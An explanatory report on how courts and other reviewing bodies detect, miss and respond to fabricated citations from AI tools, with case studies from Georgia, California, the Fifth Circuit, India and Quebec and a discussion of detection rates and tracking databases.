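# How Well Higher-Level Review Catches Fabrication in AI-Assisted Work

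## What does it mean to re-verify AI-assisted work?

Reviewing bodies, such as courts of appeal, scientific journals, audit inspectors and safety regulators, examine work that other people have already checked at a lower level. More and more of that work starts as text from an AI language model, which sometimes contains cases, references or quotations that do not exist. Re-verifying the work means going back to the underlying sources, for example by pulling the case, opening the paper or finding the bank record. In a good deal of ordinary review, the reviewing body instead relies on the lower level's checks.

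*Reynolds v. State*, 306 Ga. 630 (2019), does not exist. In 2025 Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, Georgia, was opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. Leslie used AI tools to find more authority on ineffective assistance of counsel, the claim that a defendant's own lawyer served her badly, and the results included *Reynolds*. She cited it in a proposed order, a draft ruling that the trial court had told her to write for the judge to adopt. On August 28 she emailed the draft to the judge, a law clerk and Payne's lawyer, and the clerk acknowledged it twelve minutes later. On September 12 the court filed its order denying the new trial, with *Reynolds* cited on pages 10 and 22. These dates come from an affidavit in Mosley and Leslie (2026), *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney*, submitted to the Georgia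 Supreme Court during Payne's appeal.

Leslie swore that she did not look up *Reynolds*, the invented case. Somebody at the trial court read the draft closely enough to change it. The signed version is marked "Reviewed and edited by the Court", and Leslie found revisions on at least nine pages, but the invented case remained. Payne's lawyer had a copy for two weeks before the order issued, and had an obvious interest in finding fault with it. The matter came out in open court in March 2026, when Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie at oral argument that there were at least five citations to cases that don't exist (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist*, 2026). Writing for the majority in *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) complained of the time and resources the court had spent on discovering the misconduct.

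Mixon (2026) named this pattern in *Citation Laundering*. An invented authority gains credibility with each official document it enters, because each person accepts it on the basis that the previous person did. Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, was writing about a dispute over a dog in which a fake precedent went from a Reddit article into a signed order. One lawyer in that case told the appeal court she had assumed that citations in the official record "had already been vetted", according to the opinion reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*.

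Some judges now ask filers to vouch for their citations. Emadi (2026), in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, requires certification for briefs and proposed orders in one division of a Georgia trial court. A certificate gives the court somebody to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that a cited case exists, since a lawyer who trusted the chatbot may well sign in good faith.

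### Five kinds of citation error

Fabrication is material that is presented as real but does not exist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A hallucinated citation is a fabricated citation that came from a language model. Misrepresentation is citing a real source for something that isn't in it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) develops a finer classification from American court filings and bases a test of automated checkers on it.

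| Class | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | *Reynolds v. State*, 306 Ga. 630 | A lookup |
| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, under a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup, comparing name with number |
| Wrong page | Page 511 of a decision, where the right page is 514 | A copy with the official page numbers |
| False quotation | Words in quotation marks that the opinion does not contain | A text search of the full opinion |
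| Unsupported claim | A real defamation ruling, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point it never addresses | Reading the opinion |

The Georgia Supreme Court asked Leslie about nine citations. By her account, four cited invented cases, three attached invented quotations to real cases, and two cited real cases that did not support the argument. The first seven are fabrications, and the last two are misrepresentations. A wrong page number is usually just a mistake. Liu and colleagues call all five classes hallucinations, so their percentages cover more than fabrication.

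A lookup is quick when it finds the case. Otherwise, the checker has to decide whether the case is fake or the database is incomplete, which can take a while. CourtListener, a free repository of American court opinions, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the test set that Liu and colleagues used. Canada has a single free public database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage since 2001, so a tribunal there could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Page numbers are harder to check because, for many American cases, only the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis carry them.

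Catching unsupported claims takes a reader who knows the subject, because the citation itself looks correct. Even someone who rechecks the work can misclassify an error. In her affidavit, Leslie listed *Bryant v. State* among the cases that did not support the points she had cited them for, but Land noted that *Bryant* appears not to exist.

Whether a scientific reference counts as fabricated depends on which details are checked. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a cited reference as either existing or not, and tests only whether its title exists. GPTZero, a Canadian startup, checked more than titles when it examined papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company also flagged citations that added nonexistent authors to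 real papers. GPTZero would therefore flag a reference with a real title and invented co-authors, which a title check would miss.

### Conclusion, source and process

A reviewer can check whether the conclusion is right, whether the sources are real, or what process produced the work. Work can easily pass one of these checks and fail another, but most review concentrates on the conclusion.

In a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1940) held that an appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower tribunal gave a wrong reason for it. A judge who knows the law of citizen's arrest can therefore decide that a jury instruction was unwarranted without opening any of the cases cited in the order under review. Mosley and Leslie relied on the same reasoning when they withdrew nine authorities from their appeal brief and argued, in the same filing, that the trial court's ruling was still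 correct. The NeurIPS board reasoned similarly about papers with false references. It told Goldman that their content was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have known the right paper and only asked a language model to format the citation.

This is reasonable where the conclusion can be checked on its own, as a mathematical proof can. It works badly where the conclusion depends on how different considerations were weighed. In the California dog case, the appeal court accepted that the family court might have reached the same result with genuine law, but still found an abuse of discretion because the fake cases may have influenced the weight the judge gave to the parties' well-being. Other conclusions can be checked only through the evidence, as when an audit inspector cannot tell from a balance sheet whether the cash exists.

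Reviewers examine the process behind the work least, and sometimes they have no power to examine it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) declined to find "who (or what)" had put two fictitious cases into a Georgia divorce order, noting that the Court of Appeals cannot take evidence from outside the record. When a court does ask about provenance, meaning where the work came from and by what steps and tools, the answer can help it find other errors. In Payne's case, the Georgia Supreme Court ordered an explanation of nine citations, and Leslie reported twelve more bad ones from her trial court briefs.

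*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks what anyone can conclude about the rest of a paper from one fabricated reference, and people disagree about the answer. The program chairs of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, decided in 2026 that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the entire document, and they threw out over 100 papers that they had already accepted.

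The evidence partly supports both sides. Zhao and colleagues studied arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They estimated that by August 2025, the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. That fits the idea that papers with false references tend to have other faults. But they also found that the typical affected paper had a few bad references among mostly sound ones. A fabricated reference looks like decent evidence of a careless process but weak evidence that the result is false.

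### Who does the reviewing

An appeal court receives the trial court's ruling, the record and briefs from both sides. It normally presumes that the trial court followed the law unless the losing party shows otherwise. A lawyer may have drafted the ruling, since judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare such orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). The losing party has a reason to look for errors because it gains if the ruling turns out to be unfounded. In *Shahid*, the wife, who had lost, pointed out the fictitious cases. But the losing side is not always a reliable check, and in the dog case its own lawyer had drafted the order.

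Journals and conferences send each manuscript to a few reviewers, who are usually unpaid. The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, with three or more reviewers for each. Reviewers judge the argument and the experiments and mostly take the reference list on trust, although NeurIPS instructed its reviewers that year to flag hallucinations. The process has no opposing party, since authors want acceptance and a reviewer gains little from spending an afternoon looking up references.

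Audit inspectors, such as those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, select some of an audit firm's finished audits and review the working papers. They don't check the client's bank account or warehouse directly, and they generally treat the documents in the auditor's file as genuine unless something looks suspicious. The company and its auditor both prefer a file that shows no problems, and investors, who would have reason to object, never see it.

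Safety regulators and companies' internal review boards receive safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers tend to concentrate on whether the argument is sound, and to rely on the developer's summaries for much of the underlying evidence, such as test logs, simulation runs and literature surveys. The developer wants approval, and the people who would suffer from an accident usually have no part in the review.

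### Rates, and counts that are not rates

Suppose a law clerk checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are fabrications. The clerk flags 25 and is right about 15 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Genuine | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of items that are fabrications: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of fabrications that the check finds: 15 of 20, or 75%.
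- **Escape rate** is one minus the detection rate: 5 of 20, or 25%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are fabrications: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of genuine items that the check wrongly flags: 10 of 980, or about 1%.

Precision depends on prevalence. If the same clerk checks 10,000 citations containing the same 20 fabrications, the clerk still finds 15 but now raises about 102 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 13%. Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. If the original 20 fabrications sit in 8 briefs out of 50, they affect 2% of citations and 16% of briefs. Zhao and colleagues put hallucinated references at 0.39% of all references on arXiv in August 2025, while the NeurIPS board referred to 1.1% of papers. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of references and the second is a share of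 papers.

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many fabrications there were to find, which people seldom know. Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public datasets and identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, and the number has grown each year. Many fabrications therefore reach the courts, but we can't tell from this count how well courts catch them. The filings caught might be most of the total or a small fraction of it, and the count could be rising because of more fabrication, more people looking, or both.

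GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS and found hallucinated citations in at least 53 that reviewers had missed. There is no matching count of papers that reviewers stopped for the same fault. ACL came closer to providing both counts. Its chairs said that reviewers had identified "many" non-existent references during review, and that a final check then found over 100 more affected papers. If the chairs had given a number instead of "many", an outsider could have estimated how much the reviewers caught.

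One solution is to apply the same independent check to both the work reviewers passed and the work they stopped. Zhao and colleagues did this for arXiv, using 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got through. However, arXiv never designed its screening to audit reference lists. The estimate is also based on the statistical excess of unmatchable titles compared with the years before language models, so it doesn't cover false quotations or unsupported claims.

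The other way is a seeded test, in which researchers plant errors and so know the total from the start. The weakness is that planted errors can differ from real ones. Liu and colleagues made their false quotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, and they caution that results on such quotations may not fully carry over to the errors in real filings.

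## What do appeal courts do when a lower court relied on invented cases?

An appeal court can affirm a ruling, which leaves it in force, or reverse it and decide the point the other way. It can also vacate the ruling, which cancels it without settling who should have won, and remand the case for a fresh decision. Occasionally it reassigns the case to a different judge. Courts in the United States, India and Canada have used all of these responses when a ruling turned out to rest on invented cases. In all eight decisions below, somebody noticed the fabrication, so we can't use them to estimate how much fabrication appeal courts miss.

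| Decision | How the fabrication got in | Who had let it through | Who raised it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia, June 2025 | Winning side's proposed order | Trial judge | Losing party, on appeal | Vacated, new hearing |
| *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, California, March 2026 | Losing side's proposed order | Lawyers on both sides, temporary judge | Losing party, on appeal | Affirmed |
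| *Payne v. State*, Georgia, May 2026 | Winning side's proposed order | Defence lawyer, trial judge | Georgia's highest court | Vacated, new order |
| *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia, June 2026 | Winning side's proposed order | Trial judge | Appeal judges mention it in their opinion | Reversed on the law |
| *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, US Fifth Circuit, October 2026 | Judge's law clerk, using AI | Judge, in two versions of an order | State's lawyers and a news outlet | Vacated, new judge |
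| *Gummadi Usha Rani*, India, February 2026 | Trial court's order | Trial court | Losing party, in the High Court | High Court affirmed, Supreme Court stepped in |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India, July 2026 | Tribunal's own research | Tribunal, appeal tribunal | Losing party, in the Supreme Court | Both rulings set aside |
| *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, Canada, April 2026 | Arbitrator's award | Arbitrator | Losing parties, in court | Annulled, new arbitrator |

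### Three orders from Georgia

Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in July 2022 after serving the papers by publication, a form of notice for people whose address is unknown. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not looked hard enough for her. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited two invented cases in opposing the request. The order denying it cited both cases and listed Lynch as the person who had prepared it.

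Shahid told the Court of Appeals that the two cases did not exist. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one used to support a demand for legal fees.

The appeal judges had no transcript of the trial court hearing, which was a problem for Shahid because Georgia appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law when a transcript is missing. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases in the order were enough to rebut that presumption and made meaningful review impossible. The court vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow. It did not decide how the fake cases had got into the order or whether Esaam had searched properly. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, said he had never before seen a court note a citation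 to a non-existent case in a judge's ruling.

In Hannah Payne's murder case, Georgia's highest court found the bad citations itself and could trace them to the prosecutor. According to the court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, said at oral argument that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft, since the trial court had revised it. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her trial court briefs, and she later admitted using AI software for both the briefs and the draft.

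Leslie reported twelve more bad citations from her briefs, one of which, *Bryant v. State*, was also in the trial court's order. The justices then noticed that the order cited *Hamm v. State*, which Leslie had missed in her recheck and which does not support the point she had cited it for. These two cases, which were not on the court's first list of nine, brought the order's total to at least eleven bad citations.

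All the justices agreed to vacate the order. They told the trial court to write a new one with no fictitious or misattributed citations, and they barred both sides' lawyers from preparing it. They also suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal education before returning. Two justices dissented, but only from the decision to admonish the district attorney's office. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the new order must come from Judge Jewel Scott, whose court issued the first one. The justices have not yet considered whether Payne should get a new trial.

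A month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with another order that one side's lawyer had drafted. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes the judges, who found at least one hallucinated case, misquotations of real ones, and a failure to follow binding Georgia precedent. They called it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of this. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the court overturned the order and held the school district immune from some of the race discrimination claims that Black former principals had brought. The judges thought the ruling was wrong regardless of the invented case, and because immunity is largely a question of law, they could decide it from genuine precedent without waiting for a better order.

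### The order that survived

The California case *Torres Campos v. Munoz* ended differently. Joan Torres wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, and his former partner, Leslie Munoz, opposed him with a declaration that cited an invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*. After a hearing, a commissioner sitting as a temporary judge ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and a second invented case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, and the commissioner approved it as matching her oral ruling.

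Torres appealed, but missed the deadline for his opening brief and had to ask the Court of Appeal to reinstate the case. Munoz's lawyer cited both invented cases against him, and the court refused. Torres's side did not say the cases were fake until its second request. Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied two more invented citations and an invented decision date for it. She backed down when the court demanded a copy.

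In an opinion that the State Bar of California reprints, the judges agreed with Torres that the commissioner should not have relied on fictional cases. Torres lost anyway because he had forfeited the point. A party generally can't complain on appeal about an error that it could have raised in the trial court but didn't. Torres had not objected there, and his own lawyer had drafted the order. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined because doing so would have excused his lawyer's failure to check the citations. They fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000.

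Appeal courts usually consider only the points the parties raise. The California judges gave the standard reasons for this, which are that a trial judge can easily correct a mistake if somebody mentions it in time, and that the rule stops parties from noticing an error, keeping quiet, and raising it on appeal only if they lose.

The rule works well for errors that a competent lawyer would notice in the courtroom, such as the exclusion of a witness. But a fabricated citation looks correct until somebody looks it up, so a lawyer who fails to check it won't know to object. The California court answered that lawyers have a duty to check. That gives later litigants a reason to be careful, but it leaves the parties bound by an order that the court itself had found to rest on fictional law.

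Payne's lawyer also had the proposed order for two weeks and did not object, but the Georgia Supreme Court vacated it without mentioning forfeiture. The court may have treated her case differently because the prosecution had drafted the order, she was serving a life sentence, and the justices had found the problem themselves.

### Why proposed orders keep coming up

A lawyer for one of the parties drafted the order in all four of these cases. Eight decisions are too few to measure how often invented cases get into orders this way, but it's easy to see why it happens.

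A judge who receives a proposed order has usually already decided the case, and reads the draft to check that it matches the decision. The California commissioner approved the proposed order she received on that basis. A judge making this comparison can easily miss an invented case that supports the decision. The judge may recognise the case from the parties' earlier filings. In both *Shahid* and *Payne*, the winning side had cited the invented cases in its briefs before they appeared in the order.

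The drafter wants an order that will survive an appeal, and citing extra authority seems to help. Leslie was looking for extra authority when her AI tools gave her *Reynolds*. The opposing lawyer has just lost and probably checks the draft for unfair findings, not for whether its cases exist. Once the judge signs the draft, it carries the court's name and benefits from the presumption that trial courts follow the law.

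Rules about judges' use of AI may not cover invented cases that come from lawyers' drafts. In September 2025, California adopted a standard under which judicial officers who use generative AI should verify its output. Eight days after the *Torres Campos* decision, the court added a footnote saying that the standard seems to apply only when judges or their own staff use the tools, and that checking lawyers' drafts is equally important. The Georgia Supreme Court urged trial judges to read every proposed order knowing that AI may have helped write it. Some judges, such as Emadi, have put the burden on lawyers by requiring certification. The simplest remedy would be for judges to write their own orders, as Georgia's justices required in Payne's case, but the California judges accepted that trial courts must often rely on the parties for drafting.

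### A judge's own draft

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the fabrications came from the judge's own staff, so a ban on lawyers' drafts would not have helped. On July 20, 2025, District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the errors in his order went well beyond citations. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been in the case, attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record.

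The state's lawyers flagged errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and took the first version off the public docket. The corrected version still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, even though Mississippi Today, a news outlet, had questioned the citation that month.

In a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, as a drafting assistant, and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, which includes cite-checking software. This explains the first version, but Wingate does not mention the fake case in the corrected one. He has since required a second law clerk to review every draft, and his staff now print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Printing the cases takes little effort and exposes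 invented ones, because staff cannot print a case that does not exist, but it would not catch a real case that fails to support the point.

The state asked Wingate to put the first version back on the docket. Its lawyers expected the case to reach the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, and wanted a clear record, according to News From The States. Wingate refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". The appeal judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" to have it. A reviewing body can't trace a fabrication if the lower level has removed the version that contained it.

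In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether the case should go to another judge, News From The States reported. Two months later the court vacated the preliminary injunction that Wingate had gone on to issue against the law and ordered that the case be reassigned. Smith's opinion criticised Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent as well as for the fabrications, so it is hard to say whether the fabrications would have been enough on their own. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Arrington (2026) notes in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that Mississippi can enforce the law while the case continues.

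Reassigning a case to a new judge is a stronger remedy than an ordinary remand. A judge who has to redo her own ruling has already made up her mind, and may find real cases to support the same conclusion. A new judge hasn't already decided the case, but needs time to learn it.

### India's Supreme Court

Two judges of India's Supreme Court, Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, have taken the strictest position on this question. They first faced it in a property dispute. A trial court had appointed a lawyer to inspect the land, and when the defendants objected to his report, the court dismissed their objections, relying on four invented judgments. The defendants noticed and went to the High Court of Andhra Pradesh. The High Court recognised that the judgments were AI-generated and added a caution, but it considered the dispute on its merits and upheld the trial court's decision.

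In a February 2026 interim order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the two judges of the Supreme Court of India said they were concerned with the process of adjudication, not the decision on the merits. They considered relying on fake judgments to be misconduct, not just an error. They temporarily stopped the trial court from acting on the inspection report and asked the Attorney General and the Bar Council for their views. They had not yet decided what should happen to a ruling that relied on fake judgments but might still be correct.

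The Supreme Court of India decided what to do about a lower court's reliance on invented cases in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* in July 2026. The bank had applied to put Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another firm's loan, into insolvency. The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai admitted the application in August 2024, citing six precedents. Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, and an appeal tribunal dismissed her case in September 2025.

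The appeal tribunal had evidently looked at the guarantee. When Singh argued that a restructuring had passed the company's liabilities to another firm, the tribunal answered by citing clause 8 of the deed, under which the guarantee survives a merger. It then recited all six precedents, with their citations, in one sentence about the lower tribunal's reasoning. Looking them up would have exposed several as fake, so it seems that nobody at the appeal tribunal did. According to the Supreme Court's record, Singh's arguments there did not mention the fake cases.

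Singh's lawyer raised the problem at the start of the Supreme Court hearing, and the judges checked all six precedents themselves. Three did not exist, two were real cases with invented paragraphs, and one had the citation of a real judgment but a wrong name and an invented paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

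The court set aside both rulings and sent the application back to the tribunal, preferably for a decision within two weeks. It said that a ruling must be set aside if even "an iota" of fake material enters the decision-making, whether or not the material affects the result. It also directed the Bar Council to set up a committee on lawyers who submit fake precedents, and said that judges would find it hard to verify every case a lawyer cites. These remarks fit the case poorly, since by the bank's account no lawyer had supplied the fake precedents.

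### An arbitrator in Quebec

The strict position is easiest to question when the ruling looks right on genuine law, and one Canadian case comes close to that. A care provider in Montreal claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years later. An arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

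In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court went through each authority that the original decision-maker had cited for his own reasoning and found them all fictitious. Nobody could find the scholarly article, the reference numbers of three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and a legal database confirmed that a cited arbitration award did not exist. The health authority argued that only expert evidence could prove the use of AI, but Sheehan thought the failed lookups were enough to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

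Quebec courts can't review the merits of an arbitration award or annul one for a legal mistake, so this award would have stood if the arbitrator had misread real cases. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, with a 120-day limit, in a construction contract. Sheehan annulled the award on procedural grounds, because the parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide their dispute and Sheehan inferred from the fictitious references that he had handed the job to a machine. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the judgment as the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

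The inference could be wrong, because the arbitrator may have made up his own mind about the deadline and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless, but it would not be delegating the decision. Sheehan relied on the fact that all of the authorities were false, and said an award with a few wrong references, or one where AI played a minor part, might survive.

### Does a fake authority matter if the result is right?

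Appeal courts normally leave a ruling alone if the lower court's error was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the outcome. Similarly, the U.S. Supreme Court has a rule that a correct decision stands even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. On this view, relying on an invented case is a very bad reason, but the decision would still stand if it was correct.

The best argument for treating fake authorities as harmless is that the winning party may have done nothing wrong. If the bank's affidavit is correct, the bank never cited a fake case. It still lost an order it had held for almost two years, although its clause 8 argument does not depend on any of the six precedents and the Supreme Court did not say the argument was wrong. Vacating a sound ruling also puts everyone through a second hearing that may well end the same way. And if a single fake citation can undo a ruling, a party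 who spots one early has a reason to keep quiet until the decision comes out, which is the gamesmanship the forfeiture rule exists to prevent.

The argument for treating the whole ruling as tainted is that a higher court often can't tell whether the result was right. California law leaves pet custody to the court's discretion, so nobody can say what the commissioner would have decided without *Twigg*. The Quebec Superior Court made a related point, quoting an earlier judgment that said a judge often learns a first impression was wrong only by trying to justify it in writing. If a chatbot supplies the justification, the conclusion may still be correct, but nobody has tested it in this way.

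These arguments apply to different kinds of ruling. In *Henry County Schools*, the appeal judges could work out the law of immunity for themselves, so they didn't need to know what the trial judge would have done without the hallucinated case. In *Shahid*, the outcome depended on how hard a husband had looked for his wife, and the appeal court couldn't tell that without a transcript. An appeal court that can redo the reasoning from genuine sources has good reason to decide the point itself. Otherwise, it has little choice but to send the case back.

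*Gummadi Usha Rani* is the hard case for this approach, because the High Court reconsidered the merits and the Supreme Court still objected, partly over accountability. When a ruling is upheld on other grounds, nobody answers for the fake judgments, and a litigant who has seen a court rely on invented law has reason to distrust the next decision too.

Sheehan's test falls between these positions. He asked how serious the procedural breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. He stressed that an ordinary appeal court, which can review the merits, might uphold a correct ruling despite the same breach. The Indian rule is much simpler to apply, but read literally it would undo a judgment even if it cited fifty sound authorities and one fake in a footnote. Sheehan's test avoids that result, but it requires a judge to estimate how much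 a non-existent case influenced another decision-maker's reasoning.

The rule also affects who checks the citations. If fake citations never matter when the result is right, a losing party gains little by looking up the cases in a ruling. The Indian rule gives that party a strong reason to look up every one. California's forfeiture rule encourages earlier checking, before the judge signs the ruling, when errors are easiest to correct. Fines and suspensions can also encourage checking without disturbing the ruling, as the fine on Munoz's lawyer did in *Torres Campos*. They are less useful when a judge or tribunal introduces the fabrication. The Fifth Circuit took the case away from Wingate but imposed no sanction on him. India's Supreme Court set aside the Mumbai tribunal's ruling and sent the case back to it, but announced no sanction against the tribunal.

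## Who finds invented citations in court, and how many are missed?

An appeal court can respond to an invented citation only if somebody has noticed it, and nobody knows how many go unnoticed. The best public record of those that are noticed is a database that Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, started in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

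### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings in which the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries concern fake citations. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls, and says he does not track fake citations more broadly. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

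An invented citation therefore enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and the ruling reaches Charlotin. If a lawyer spots a fake case and the other side withdraws its brief before a judge mentions the problem, the citation will probably never be included. An entry also doesn't mean that anyone was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

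The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. New cases may now be arriving more slowly. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools.

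Some of this decline may be due to rulings reaching the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only 712 of those when the year began, so about a quarter reached Charlotin later. If rulings from the summer of 2026 arrive as slowly, the third-quarter figure could end up close to the first-quarter figure.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. The pattern in Britain is similar. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its hundred entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, though the entries include suspected and disputed cases.

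Judges are rarely recorded as the source of invented citations. A revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that, in April 2026, listed 16 judges among the sources of 1,345 incidents. The true number could be much higher, because an invented case in a ruling usually comes to light only if the losing party looks it up. When a lawyer cites one in a brief, the opposing side will read the brief before the judge rules.

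### Why the count is not a rate

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. This is almost certainly far too low an estimate of how often fabrication happens. The 955 cases include only fakes that somebody caught, as Clio acknowledges, while the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Many of the 40 million probably never produced a brief that cited case law.

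Even the number of published rulings is uncertain. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin had 1,058 American cases in early June 2026, while the commercial database Lexis had put hallucination warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

A researcher could measure what courts miss by drawing filings at random, looking up every citation, and checking the docket for objections to the fakes. No published study appears to have done this for either lawyers' briefs or judges' opinions. Liu and colleagues ran their checking software on some state supreme court briefs from before language models and found several citation errors. This suggests that a bad citation may have nothing to do with AI, but it doesn't give a rate.

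A proper study would have to be large. If one brief in 200 contained an invented case, a random sample of 2,000 briefs would turn up about ten. That would be enough for a rough estimate of prevalence, but too few to show much about how often opponents and judges catch invented cases.

### Opponents, judges and outsiders

The opposing side can check a brief's citations when it responds, and the judge's staff can check them before the ruling. Nobody seems to have counted how often each of them finds invented citations. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often point them out and that judges sometimes do. A Thomson Reuters search of about a month of American rulings found 22 cases in which "courts or opposing parties" had identified non-existent citations, but it did not count the two groups separately.

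In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn coded who had filed the bad citations in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms involved. Opponents identified some of the fakes and courts identified others, but she did not code who identified each one.

A breakdown of who first noticed the fake citations would show the minimum share that opponents miss. If, for example, the judge was the first to notice in 30 of every 100 contested cases on record, opponents would have missed at least 30% of the fakes put in front of them. The true figure would be higher, because opponents also missed any fakes that nobody noticed.

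Opposing parties can be very good at finding invented citations when they try. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer found that six cases in the defendant's opening brief did not exist. The defendant's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and kept citing fake cases, until the appeal papers contained 23. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, which the defendants also caught.

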